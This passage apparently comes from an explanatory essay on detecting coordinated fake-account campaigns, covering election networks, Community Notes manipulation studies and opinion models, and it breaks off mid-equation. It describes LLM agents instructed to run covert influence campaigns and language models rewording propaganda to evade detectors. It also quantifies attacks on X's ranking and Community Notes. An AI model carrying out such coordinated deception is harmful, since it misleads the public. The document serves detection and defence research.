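The method starts with a trace, a recorded action that accounts can have in common, such as sharing the same link, using the same hashtags in the same order, reposting the same post or posting at the same moment. Minici and colleagues chose shared links as the trace. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) gives the usual reasoning, which is that several accounts may well share the same link, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time unless they coordinate.

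Sharing a rare link is better evidence than sharing one that everybody has seen, so rare links get more weight. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use, the weight of link *j* is

weight(j) = ln( 1 + N / n(j) )

where N is the number of accounts and n(j) is the number that shared the link. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts. A news story that 500 of them shared has a weight of ln 3 = 1.10, and a page that only five shared has a weight of ln 201 = 5.30.

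The table shows how often four of these accounts shared each link. The news story is the popular link, and only five accounts shared each of the others.

| Account | News story | Mock news site | Gardening page | Cycling page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gina | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each count by its weight gives Finn the numbers (2.20, 5.30) for the first two links and Gina (1.10, 10.61). Their cosine similarity is

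(2.20 × 1.10 + 5.30 × 10.61) / (5.74 × 10.66) = 0.96

where 5.74 and 10.66 are the magnitudes of the two lists. Ana and Ben have only the news story in common, so their similarity is

(2.20 × 2.20) / (5.74 × 5.74) = 0.15

Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.80.

The method then discards weak similarities. With a cutoff of 0.9, only the link between Finn and Gina remains. The researchers infer these links from what the accounts did, whereas SybilRank uses friendships that users chose.

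Minici and colleagues looked for clusters by calculating each account's eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account is similar to many others that also score highly. Their network for May had about 2,000 accounts and 7,000 links between them. They kept the accounts above the 99th percentile, then examined the profiles, posts and websites directly.

### The network on X

This left 34 accounts in one dense cluster. They supported the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, and promoted websites that posed as news outlets. Four of the sites had identical content under different names. The sites carried the logo of a YouTube channel that some of the accounts also promoted in their biographies.

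Fifteen of the accounts had the same sentence in their biographies, including the misspelling "clik on the link below". Two had the same profile and cover pictures. These matches are the best evidence that the method had found a real group, because it compared only links, not profiles. The shared websites are weaker evidence, since the method selects accounts that share links.

Minici and colleagues then looked for accounts with very similar link-sharing in June and July, which brought the total to 40. Over the three months, the network posted about 15,500 links to six mock news sites. Four accounts also posted AI-generated images that mocked Joe Biden or showed Trump as powerful.

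The study doesn't identify who ran the network. The network's politics suggest a campaign to help Trump, but someone trying to earn money from visits to partisan websites might have behaved in much the same way. By October 25, 2024, less than two weeks before the election, X had suspended eight of the original 34 accounts and restricted two.

By July 1, more than 500 accounts had shared at least one of the sites. Posts linking to the sites averaged 5,600 a day, then fell in late June and settled at about 1,000 a day. The YouTube channel had received over 30,000 engagements. Minici and colleagues conclude that the campaign had gained considerable traction on X.

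That conclusion depends on the other 460 or so accounts belonging to ordinary users, which the study doesn't establish. The 40 known accounts posted only about 170 of these links a day on average, so the others must have posted most of them. If there were about 500 accounts in all, 5,600 posts a day would be around 11 each, which is a lot for people who had just come across a website they liked. Some of the other accounts may have been part of the same operation, particularly since the researchers set their cutoff high to avoid accusing genuine users.

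Other operations seem to differ widely in their ability to spread posts. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) simulated how posts spread through the repost networks of past state-backed campaigns. In several campaigns, but not in others, the campaign's accounts were at least as well placed to spread posts as the same number of accounts chosen for their central positions.

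### Telegram and Facebook

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, several of the same researchers (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) searched data from X, Telegram and Facebook together for May and June 2024, looking for near-identical text as well as shared links. They identified 764 accounts on X, 233 channels on Telegram and 25 accounts on Facebook as coordinated. On each platform, the accounts found through links barely overlapped with those found through text, so a search that uses only one trace can miss most of the groups that another would find.

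On Telegram, about 1% of the channels posted nearly half of the links to Russian state media. The median post from a coordinated channel received 297 views, forwards and replies, while more than half of the posts from other channels received none. Coordination may have contributed to this difference, but the study doesn't show that it did, because large channels may be more likely to share the same material.

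The Facebook result shows how the method can go wrong. All 16 accounts that Cinus and colleagues found there through similar text were connected to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. These accounts made up nearly two-thirds of the Facebook accounts on the list. They coordinated in the sense that they posted the same material, but Cinus and colleagues found almost nothing misleading in it.

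### Videos on TikTok

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to 793,000 election videos posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024. Links between users matter less on TikTok, which chooses videos for its main feed largely by how people respond to them. A group of accounts can therefore try to reach a large audience without first gaining followers.

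Hashtag order was one of the most useful traces. In August, the researchers used it to find 68 accounts whose names all began with the same presidential candidate's name. One sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 of their video descriptions. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and often used identical videos. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices, which fell into nine distinct types.

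Other groups had less to do with politics. One sold merchandise for both parties, and another copied a popular account about the stock market. A third used election keywords to attract viewers to appeals for families in Gaza, and some of its accounts shared the same payment link. Detecting coordination doesn't show whether a group is spreading propaganda or selling something, although the content usually does.

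Several signals failed to identify coordinated accounts on TikTok. Comments on the same news video were similar because people were responding to the same thing, and video transcripts matched because many users had included the same rally clips. TikTok's tools for responding to another person's video also revealed no suspicious groups, since ordinary users constantly use them to argue about politics.

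Video replies produced a cluster of strongly partisan users. Luceri and colleagues checked whether these users posted at the same times, repeated the same words, or had similar biographies, pictures or links. They found nothing in common except politics and concluded that the users were acting independently.

The timing and duplicated videos are strong evidence that the 68 accounts in August were centrally controlled, but it is less clear how much they concealed. Their videos carried a watermark naming them as the candidate's "team", so viewers could tell that they shared an allegiance. Some clusters from September are better examples of deception. In one cluster, also of 68 accounts, 21 had automatically generated names, and these often had empty biographies and suspiciously high follower counts.

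### How similar is too similar

Fans, activists and people following the same news event can behave alike without deceiving anyone. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually can't verify intent directly. They recommend combining evidence about the content, the accounts and their coordination, then asking whether the people involved disclosed what they were doing.

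A percentile cutoff doesn't solve this problem, because keeping the most central 1% of accounts produces a list even when nobody is coordinating. The length of the list also depends largely on the cutoff, so neither the 34 accounts on X nor the 68 on TikTok is an estimate of how many coordinated accounts there were. To make their cutoffs for shared links less arbitrary, Cinus and colleagues raised the similarity and centrality cutoffs together and looked for the point where even the loosest remaining group became densely connected.

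Silva and colleagues instead calculate how similar two accounts would be by chance. Their program shuffles the links or hashtags among accounts, while approximately preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. It does this 100,000 times for each combination of activity levels. If β of the random similarities are at least as high as the real one, the pair's p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

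In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair, because people who use hundreds of popular hashtags inevitably have many in common. A cutoff of 0.7 would have flagged both pairs.

A low p-value for one pair is still weak evidence, because a thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, and up to about 5,000 of those could have p-values below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore multiply a pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiply the results across all the accounts that a given account shares something with. The final number can rank accounts for review, though it isn't a true probability.

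They tested this ranking on nine past operations that the platform had already identified. On average, it placed a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen ordinary one 75% of the time. The figure was close to 100% for one Venezuelan operation but only 34% for an Iranian one, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts. The test left out accounts with too little activity to compare, including more than 80% of those in a Chinese operation.

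The shuffling doesn't account for people's interests. Two independent gardeners share more gardening links than chance would predict, and so do two supporters of the same candidate. Human reviewers still have to decide whether the similarity indicates coordination, and they may be inclined to see it in accounts that a program has already flagged. A stronger check would mix flagged accounts with random ones and not tell reviewers which were which.

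Researchers and platforms may mistake legitimate political activity for manipulation. For example, a protest group that asks its members to post the same link at noon produces much the same posting pattern as a botnet. Luceri and colleagues warn that someone could also use methods for detecting coordinated accounts to suppress dissent.

### Campaigns that reword every message

Language models could make shared wording less useful as evidence of coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this in *TeleTwin* with invented campaigns, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They added 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels to a collection of real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran. The artificial channels mixed ordinary posts with fictional stories the campaign was meant to spread. The researchers never posted any of this to Telegram.

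A detector that looked for identical text found every channel when the campaign copied its messages, but did no better than guessing when a language model reworded them. Detectors that looked for shared links or simultaneous posting also failed when those signs were absent.

A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. Its embeddings place a sentence close to its translation, so it could match English posts with Russian ones. When each channel posted the campaign's stories four times a day, it ranked the campaign's channels above ordinary ones almost perfectly, even if each channel wrote in its own style.

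The detection method was much less useful when campaign channels posted a vaguer story only once a day. It still ranked a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 87% to 94% of the time, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. At the threshold needed to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest of these campaigns, it also flagged 17% of ordinary channels.

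The detector made these mistakes more often for some political groups than for others. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. These differences probably arise because channels that relay the same news agencies or state media resemble each other. Some of the groups were small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the exact percentages are unreliable. If a platform removed channels automatically on this evidence, it would punish some political communities far more than others.

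Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built TeleTwin, a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model ran 100 channels based on real ones. In TeleTwin, even the detector that compared meaning ranked channels correctly only about 60% of the time. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real channels, so the campaign no longer stood out. This is a good reason to distrust detectors that researchers have tested only in simulations. Real platforms may develop the same problem if more people use language models to write their posts.

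In some runs, ordinary simulated channels began to repeat the campaign's stories in their own words. The detector then flagged some of them too, since an account persuaded by a campaign can look like one it controls.

### Whether AI agents still leave traces

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents that chose their own actions. Ten of the agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version, these ten knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they periodically agreed on a strategy.

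The campaign agents left clear traces in all three. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the ordinary agents. The similarity of what they reposted rose from 0.28 when they knew only their goal to 0.35 when they planned together, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary agents. Learning who their teammates were alone increased the share of their reposts that went to each other from 82% to 96%.

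Some of the gap in wording probably comes from political differences rather than from coordination, because all ten campaign agents promoted the same candidate while the ordinary agents were divided between two political sides. A better comparison would be with independent agents who supported that candidate. The reposting result is more convincing because reposting changed when the agents learned about each other, although their goal stayed the same.

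The agents' task was to spread a message, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if they also tried to hide their connections. Together with the Telegram tests, the experiment suggests that varying the wording isn't enough to hide an active campaign, because its members still have to repeat an idea or promote each other. A campaign that rarely does either may escape notice, but people also get fewer chances to see its message.

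### Changes over time and reused accounts

An account's history may still provide evidence after its wording changes. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) write each account's history as a string of letters, as TRACE-Bot does. In one version, they divide the string into groups of four actions and measure how much each group differs from everything before it. The difference would be 1 if an account that had only written posts then made four reposts, and 0 if the mix of actions stayed the same.

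People's behaviour usually changed a little from one group to the next. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because somebody had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence operation tended to change in similar ways, but the pattern differed between operations, so a detector trained on one campaign's pattern might miss the next campaign. In some operations, including one from Uganda, the accounts' actions changed much as ordinary users' did.

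Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, begin with the result of the manipulation instead of the accounts. For each product and period, their program measures how far the ratings have moved from their usual distribution, then subtracts the movement that chance would produce. Only afterwards does it look at who took part. An account's score is

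S(u) = Σ a(u, t) × d(t)

where a(u, t) is the number of ratings that account *u* gave in period *t*, and d(t) is the unexplained movement. Suppose Finn rates three products once each when their movements are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for a score of 1.2. Ana is equally active but rates products with movements of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, for a score of 0. One distorted product proves little, but Finn keeps appearing where ratings are distorted.

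The researchers tested this by adding invented manipulators to real Amazon reviews. The score did no better than guessing when the manipulators reused their accounts least, but it ranked a manipulator above an ordinary reviewer 80% of the time when they reused them most. In a test with two kinds of manipulation, adding this score to a measure of which accounts repeatedly acted together raised that rate from 75% to 87%.

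The method can't find accounts that an operator uses once and discards, but accounts that look established take time or money to acquire, which gives operators a reason to reuse them. A high score doesn't prove intent, because a genuine reviewer might happen to buy several products that someone else was manipulating.

### Access to platform data

Outside researchers could do much of this work only because platforms had once shared more data. Silva and colleagues tested nine operations using accounts that the platform had identified and released, and Ariyarathne and colleagues used Twitter data from before the company became X. Methods published in 2026 therefore depend on examples of how operators behaved years earlier. Silva and colleagues write that data on past and current operations is extremely difficult to obtain because most platforms lack transparency.

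Limited access to platform data also left gaps in the election studies. Cinus and colleagues got their Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that had closed by the time they published. For X, the researchers collected what was publicly visible on its website. TikTok offers researchers a data service, but Luceri and colleagues had to supplement it with outside tools and still couldn't study reposts properly. They also couldn't retrieve comments from some deleted videos or suspended accounts, which often matter most.

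Telegram lets researchers collect messages from public channels but publishes no data on the accounts it removes. This is partly why Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to invent their campaigns.

Minici and colleagues had only the public posts, but X could use its records of devices and IP addresses to investigate whether the hundreds of other accounts that shared the mock news sites in 2024 belonged to separate people.

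## Coordinated ratings and blocks on X

Coordinated accounts can also use a platform's systems against other people. On X, many accounts can block and report the same person, or vote together on which corrections appear under posts. Outsiders know much more about the voting, because X publishes the votes.

### A disputed vulnerability

At the end of March 2023, Twitter published part of its recommendation code. Within days, somebody complained that mass blocking could manipulate it, and the complaint became an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) describes how groups of accounts could lower a target account's reputation score by coordinating to unfollow, mute, block and report that account. According to the entry, attackers did this in March and April 2023.

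*CVE-2023-29218* (2023), an entry on the website of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The score is based on broad categories, such as whether an attacker needs special access, and doesn't measure how much reach anyone lost. The entry's description names no victims.

The company replied that letting people unfollow, mute, block and report, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". The change history at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that MITRE added this reply in June 2023 and marked the entry as disputed.

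The company's reply is reasonable for independent blocks, but it doesn't address the arranged blocks in the complaint. An account that a thousand people independently block probably belongs to a spammer or a bully, and a ranking system that ignored those blocks would be worse. However, a system that counts blocks can't distinguish a thousand annoyed people from one person with a thousand accounts unless it also checks whether the accounts are independent, which is the Sybil problem again.

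### What the ranking code does now

X released far more of its code in August 2026, including the weights it uses to rank posts in the "For You" feed. For each post, a model predicts how likely a particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.

By early December, a like had a weight of 0.708, a block −31.2, a mute −58.8 and a report −234, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code by the commentator Mick with help from an AI model. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another independent reading, explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and that reports need a large weight because they are so rare. People are therefore wrong to conclude from these numbers that one report cancels hundreds of likes.

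Suppose the model thinks Ana has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving out the other predictions, the post's score is

0.05 × 0.708 − 0.0001 × 234 = 0.012

If the predicted chance of a report doubled to 0.02%, the score would fall to −0.011, and the post would rank below everything with a positive score.

So a thousand reports from fake accounts don't directly lower the post's score in Ana's feed. They would lower it if they led the model to predict that Ana would report the post too. JOPR notes that coordinated reports could also affect the model's training, or moderation systems outside this formula.

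PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, says the 2023 ranking formula also used predictions, with a weight of −369 for a report, so the use of predictions shouldn't be treated as a fix for the 2023 problem. The CVE entry concerned a reputation score, so attackers may have been using a different part of the system. We therefore can't tell from the published formula whether mass blocking still works.

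The public code may also differ from what X runs. Mick found that at least one switch was missing from it, and commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted that outsiders could check whether the two match. X did add a tool that lets regular posters download a record of any labels it has applied to their account or posts. That could help the target of a reporting campaign notice a problem that followers might not see. According to JOPR, X applies 26 more checks to posts from people the viewer doesn't follow, so strangers might stop seeing the target's posts while followers still see them as usual.

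### Why one-sided support isn't enough

Community Notes lets X users add corrections or context to misleading posts. Contributors write the notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X evaluates these ratings with a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Under a simple majority vote, the side with more raters would win, and fake accounts could supply the raters. Meta has adopted a version of the bridging algorithm, and TikTok and Google have similar systems.

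The core of the algorithm is a form of matrix factorisation, the method that recommenders use to fill in missing ratings. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is the rater's tendency to be generous or harsh, and i(n) is the note's quality. f(u) is the rater's viewpoint and f(n) is the note's. Each viewpoint is a single number, positive or negative, that the program learns from the ratings alone. The main disagreement it finds is usually political.

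X normally shows a note only if its quality score, i(n), is at least 0.40. The program that calculates this score penalises large values for both quality and viewpoint, but it penalises quality five times as heavily. A note therefore gets a lower quality score when a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked it.

The average rating and the typical rater's tendency are both about 0.17, so a "helpful" rating, which counts as 1, leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 to attribute to the note. The table shows the effect of X's penalties on invented notes whose raters have viewpoints of +0.5 or −0.5.

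| Raters at +0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Note's quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful | 20 helpful | 0.54 | 0 |
| 40 helpful | none | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 400 helpful | none | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 20 helpful | 20 not helpful | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 5 helpful | 5 helpful | 0.35 | 0 |

Only the first note passes. The second has just as many helpful ratings, but they all come from one side, so the program attributes more than half of the support to viewpoint (0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33). Having ten times as many supporters barely raises the note's quality, which cannot exceed 0.293 with any number of raters at +0.5.

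The last note has support from both sides but too few ratings. The penalty pulls its quality score towards zero about as strongly as nine extra ratings would, so ten helpful ratings give a score of 10 × 0.66 / (10 + 9) = 0.35. Fourteen helpful ratings would give about 0.40, which is enough.

### Agreement that only looks broad

This makes fake votes from one side nearly useless, but a careful attacker can do better. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford University and X's Community Notes team, tested how well the core model resists coordinated voting. The model infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings, so one person's accounts can appear to hold opposed views, and their agreement then looks like consensus.

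The researchers used X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They ran everything offline and didn't manipulate any notes on the live site. In one simulation, 100 invented accounts acquired viewpoint scores from about −0.4 to 0.4, while real raters' scores range from −1 to 1.

X locks a note's status after two weeks, so they then took notes younger than that and estimated how many added ratings each would need to reach 0.40. The table shows the share of these notes that needed fewer than ten.

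| Notes with quality below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (not yet shown) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues report "up to 10.7%" as their main result, but that figure assumes fake accounts can occupy the full range of viewpoints. The better estimate for the range their simulation reached is 7.0%.

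"Quality" here is the model's own score, which can be low for an accurate note that few people have rated, so neither number is the share of false notes that an attacker could get onto X. An attack of this size could not get notes shown if raters had clearly rejected them. The most vulnerable notes already scored close to 0.40, and many of them may deserve to be shown.

The estimates could also be too high, because the program added whichever single rating helped most at each step, and a better combination might need fewer ratings. They could be too low because the study assumes that nobody else reacts. On X, a bad note that suddenly appeared under a popular post would attract more ratings, and X could then stop showing it.

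The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's quality score. In the earlier table, 40 supporters at +0.5 gave a note a quality of 0.27. If one more rater, at +1, calls the note unhelpful, its quality rises to 0.32. Because someone further out on the same side disliked the note, the model attributes less of the support to viewpoint and more to quality. The note still falls short of 0.40. Selvam and colleagues call the property "arguably undesirable", which seems too mild, since a rating system should not reward a note for an objection.

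### The protections around the model

In addition to using the core model, X looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in unusual ways, and can drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks are more useful against someone who reuses accounts for many notes than against someone who wants to change just one note.

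Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. This requirement stops crude one-sided campaigns, but Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that it adds little protection against accounts that already appear to be on both sides.

Contributors can usually rate any note, so an attacker can have all of its accounts rate the same one. X also asks some contributors to rate particular notes. A new protection called population sample filtering calculates a second quality score from only those requested ratings, and X doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much.

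Asking randomly chosen contributors to rate a note is a sound idea because it would make manipulation more expensive. Selvam and colleagues estimate that, without other protections, manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate the note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to have ten of them chosen, which would raise the estimated cost to about $3,000. Honest contributors could still rate whatever they wanted.

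But this result was calculated rather than tested, and the study doesn't report how many manipulated notes the filter stops or how many good notes it holds back. Some notes may also have too few requested ratings for a reliable second score. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) compared two sets of roughly 11,500 notes that X hadn't published. Only 5.5% of one set and 28.8% of the other had the three requested ratings that Laprevotte considered the minimum for grading a note. Notes that are about to appear may have more because they attract more attention.

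*Gaming Consensus* has seven authors. Four work on Community Notes and a fifth was an intern there, so they have an interest in the filter looking effective. But they also published an unflattering result about their own product, and they deployed the filter before publishing, which seems responsible.

### It is easier to hide a note than to promote one

An attacker may care more about removing a correction than adding one. In November 2026, Laprevotte simulated both attacks on a reconstruction of X's core model, with 10,000 notes of each kind. The attacker used either new accounts or established ones whose viewpoints and tendencies the model had already learned. The table shows the share of notes whose status the attacker could change.

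| Attack | Accounts used | 1 account | 5 accounts | 10 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a note | New | 0.1% | 2.1% | 32.1% | 69.5% |
| Promote a note | Established | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |
| Suppress a note | New | 13.6% | 48.4% | 69.1% | 84.9% |
| Suppress a note | Established | 24.4% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |

A single established account could take down almost a quarter of the notes but promote only one in 500, probably because published notes tend to score just above the 0.40 threshold. Their median quality in Laprevotte's reconstruction was 0.416, so one harsh rating is often enough to push a note below the threshold.

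Established accounts were better at suppressing notes at every attack size. New accounts were better at promoting notes once there were ten of them, but this may reflect the simulation's setup. It let the attacker choose which side each new account was on, which Laprevotte calls a worst case, so the result doesn't establish that new accounts are the greater danger. X also requires an account to be at least six months old before it can rate notes, so "new" can only mean new to rating.

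The results for promotion roughly agree with those of *Gaming Consensus*. Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten ratings could get 27% of unpublished notes published, and Laprevotte found that up to ten could promote 18% or 32%, depending on the accounts. The two studies used different notes and methods, so their agreement makes both more believable.

Both sets of numbers apply only to X's core model. Laprevotte's reconstruction passed only about 60% of the notes that the core model had published, and it left out several filters. X has also used a second scoring model since late 2025 to publish notes with fewer ratings. The real system protects certain notes slightly more against suppression, because X removes them only when they fall below 0.39 rather than 0.40. With a median of 0.416, that small margin would save some notes from a single hostile rating but probably not from five.

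### Speed against safety

X could make promotion harder by requiring more ratings, but it already publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. By then, most people who will see the post have seen it. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every requirement of the core model except the quality threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving equally good ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from qualified contributors after the first day.

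Laprevotte therefore proposes that X also publish a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X had published before. The measures include how much support and opposition came from each side. In a test on 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Raters whom X had asked to judge notes found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published.

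The proposal makes notes harder to suppress but easier to promote. Because either system can publish a note, an attacker has to manipulate both to suppress it, and one established account succeeds only 5.6% of the time instead of 24.4%. Promoting a note requires manipulating only one system, so five established accounts succeed 17.7% of the time instead of 4.0%. Laprevotte's stricter version, which requires a note to qualify even without its strongest possible supporting rating, reduces the success rate for promotion to 11.9%. But it also cuts the number of extra notes to 19,927 and loses most of the gain in speed.

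Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more damage. A false note appears to have X's endorsement, while a missing note leaves the post unchanged, which is a reason to worry more about the promotion of false notes, even though suppressing accurate ones is easier. But a group that reliably suppressed corrections to its own posts could do a lot of harm without getting a false note published.

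### Open code and open ratings

Both studies relied on the Community Notes code and ratings that X publishes, which attackers can use too. Selvam and colleagues estimate that learning how the model would score notes costs almost nothing, because the data are free. X releases ratings after a 48-hour delay, which prevents attackers from watching the current vote but not from studying how the system behaves.

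Keeping the code secret would deny attackers that information, but it wouldn't remove the weakness. The CVE entry dates the first mass-blocking attacks to March 2023, and Twitter didn't publish its code until March 31, so the attackers probably didn't need it to guess that a thousand blocks might hurt an account. Closed systems aren't obviously safer. Laprevotte reports that Meta's closed version of Community Notes published 6% of proposed notes, and that an assessment found it too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries.

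Openness has helped protect Community Notes. It let X work with outside researchers on a weakness, and it let Laprevotte, who works at Harvard, test a different publication rule against X's actual decisions. The "For You" feed is harder to examine because X publishes its code but not a record of who blocked or reported whom. X has good reason to withhold that record, since it would expose people who had reported abuse. X could instead let independent auditors test whether coordinated blocks still reduce an account's reach, which would do more to settle the 2023 dispute than another code release.

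The best defences for Community Notes still work when the attacker has read the code. One is asking a random sample of contributors for ratings, since knowing how the sampling works doesn't let an attacker choose who is in the sample.

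## How far fake accounts shift opinion

Getting a note shown on X, or persuading someone to add a contact as lajello did on aNobii, is much easier than changing what people believe. Researchers can't ethically fill a real community with falsehoods to see who changes their mind, so they often study opinion with models. They can check those models against data from real elections.

### A simulated social network

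In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a model called SimSoM to study how fake accounts affect the quality of what people see. Its network comes from 10,006 Twitter accounts that shared news links in June 2017, each following about 180 others.

People have limited attention, so each simulated user's feed holds only 15 posts, and new posts push out old ones. On each turn, a user is equally likely to write a new post or reshare one from the feed. Either way, the post enters the feeds of that user's followers.

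Every post has a quality and an appeal between 0 and 1. Quality stands for things like accuracy, and appeal for how tempting the post is to share. Real users' posts tend to have high quality and low appeal, while fake accounts' posts always have a quality of 0. The probability that a user who reshares something picks post *m* is

P(m) = a(m) e(m) r(m) / Σ a(j) e(j) r(j)

Here a is the post's appeal, e is how many times the accounts the user follows have shared it, and r falls as the post gets older. The sum runs over all the posts in the feed. The formula doesn't include quality, so a false post can spread as easily as a true one.

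Suppose Ana's feed holds three equally recent posts. Two are from real people, with appeals of 0.2 and 0.1 and two shares each. The third is from Finn, a fake account, with an appeal of 0.2 and one share. Multiplying each post's appeal by its shares gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so Ana picks Finn's post 25% of the time.

Truong and colleagues varied three tactics:

- Infiltration means getting real users to follow fake accounts. The model sets the probability that any given real user follows any given fake.
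- Deception means making false posts more tempting. The model sets the share of fake posts that have the maximum appeal of 1, about six times the average for real posts.
- Flooding means sharing a post many times so that it looks popular.

If Finn's post had an appeal of 1, Ana would pick it 63% of the time. If Finn instead shared the original post three times, Ana would pick it 50% of the time. Infiltration instead puts more fake posts into more people's feeds.

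The table shows the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds, as a share of what it would be without fake accounts.

| Infiltration | Flooding | Fake posts with maximum appeal | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | under 50% |
| 1% | 64 times | none | under 70% |
| 1% | none | all | about 70% |
| 10% | 64 times | none | 40% |
| 10% | none | all | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | all | 30% |

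Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most harm, but 10% infiltration is a lot more than it sounds. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an earlier version of the study, set the number of fakes at 5% of the number of real users, or about 500. With that many fakes, at 10% infiltration the average user would follow 50 fakes, and each fake would have about 1,000 real followers. The average fox8 account had about 60 followers outside its botnet, so the rows with 1% infiltration, where each fake has about 100 real followers, are a better guide to a botnet like fox8.

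The ranking of tactics also depends on how far the researchers pushed each one. Software can post 64 times as often with almost no effort, but multiplying an account's real followers by ten is hard. Still, platforms have good reason to concentrate on stopping fake accounts from gaining followers, because the other tactics achieve nothing if nobody follows the accounts.

### Why targeting popular users backfired

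In SimSoM, fake accounts did less damage when they gained popular users as followers than when they gained the same number of followers at random, even though popular users can pass a post to thousands of others. Once a popular user's feed is full of false posts, adding more makes no difference, and users whom the fakes ignored see better content. Targeting liberals or conservatives also did less damage to the network as a whole, although it made things worse for the targeted group.

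These results are for 10% infiltration. In the simulations by Lou and colleagues, when infiltration was 1% or less, targeting popular users did slightly more harm than choosing followers at random, especially if users reshared more than they wrote. A small operation might therefore gain something from targeting popular users. However, both versions of the model assume that popular users are as likely as anyone else to follow a fake account. In the follow-back experiment with Moroccan artists' accounts, people with many followers were less likely to follow back.

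SimSoM also leaves out unfollowing, blocking and posts that a platform recommends from strangers. More importantly for persuasion, its users have no opinions. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) describes infiltration as a way to create an illusion of broad public agreement. Infiltration may work that way, but SimSoM measures only the quality of the posts people see, so it can't show whether anyone comes to agree with them.

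### When people average their neighbours' views

Other models do include opinions. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with the average opinion of the people they follow. Researchers call an account "stubborn" if its opinion never changes. Stubborn accounts include bots with a fixed message and the accounts of some people.

Let 0 mean that someone opposes a policy and 1 that they support it. Ana follows Ben and Finn, a bot fixed at 1. Ben follows Ana and Chloe, a person fixed at 0. When the opinions stop changing, Ana's opinion *a* and Ben's opinion *b* satisfy

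a = (b + 1) / 2 and b = (a + 0) / 2

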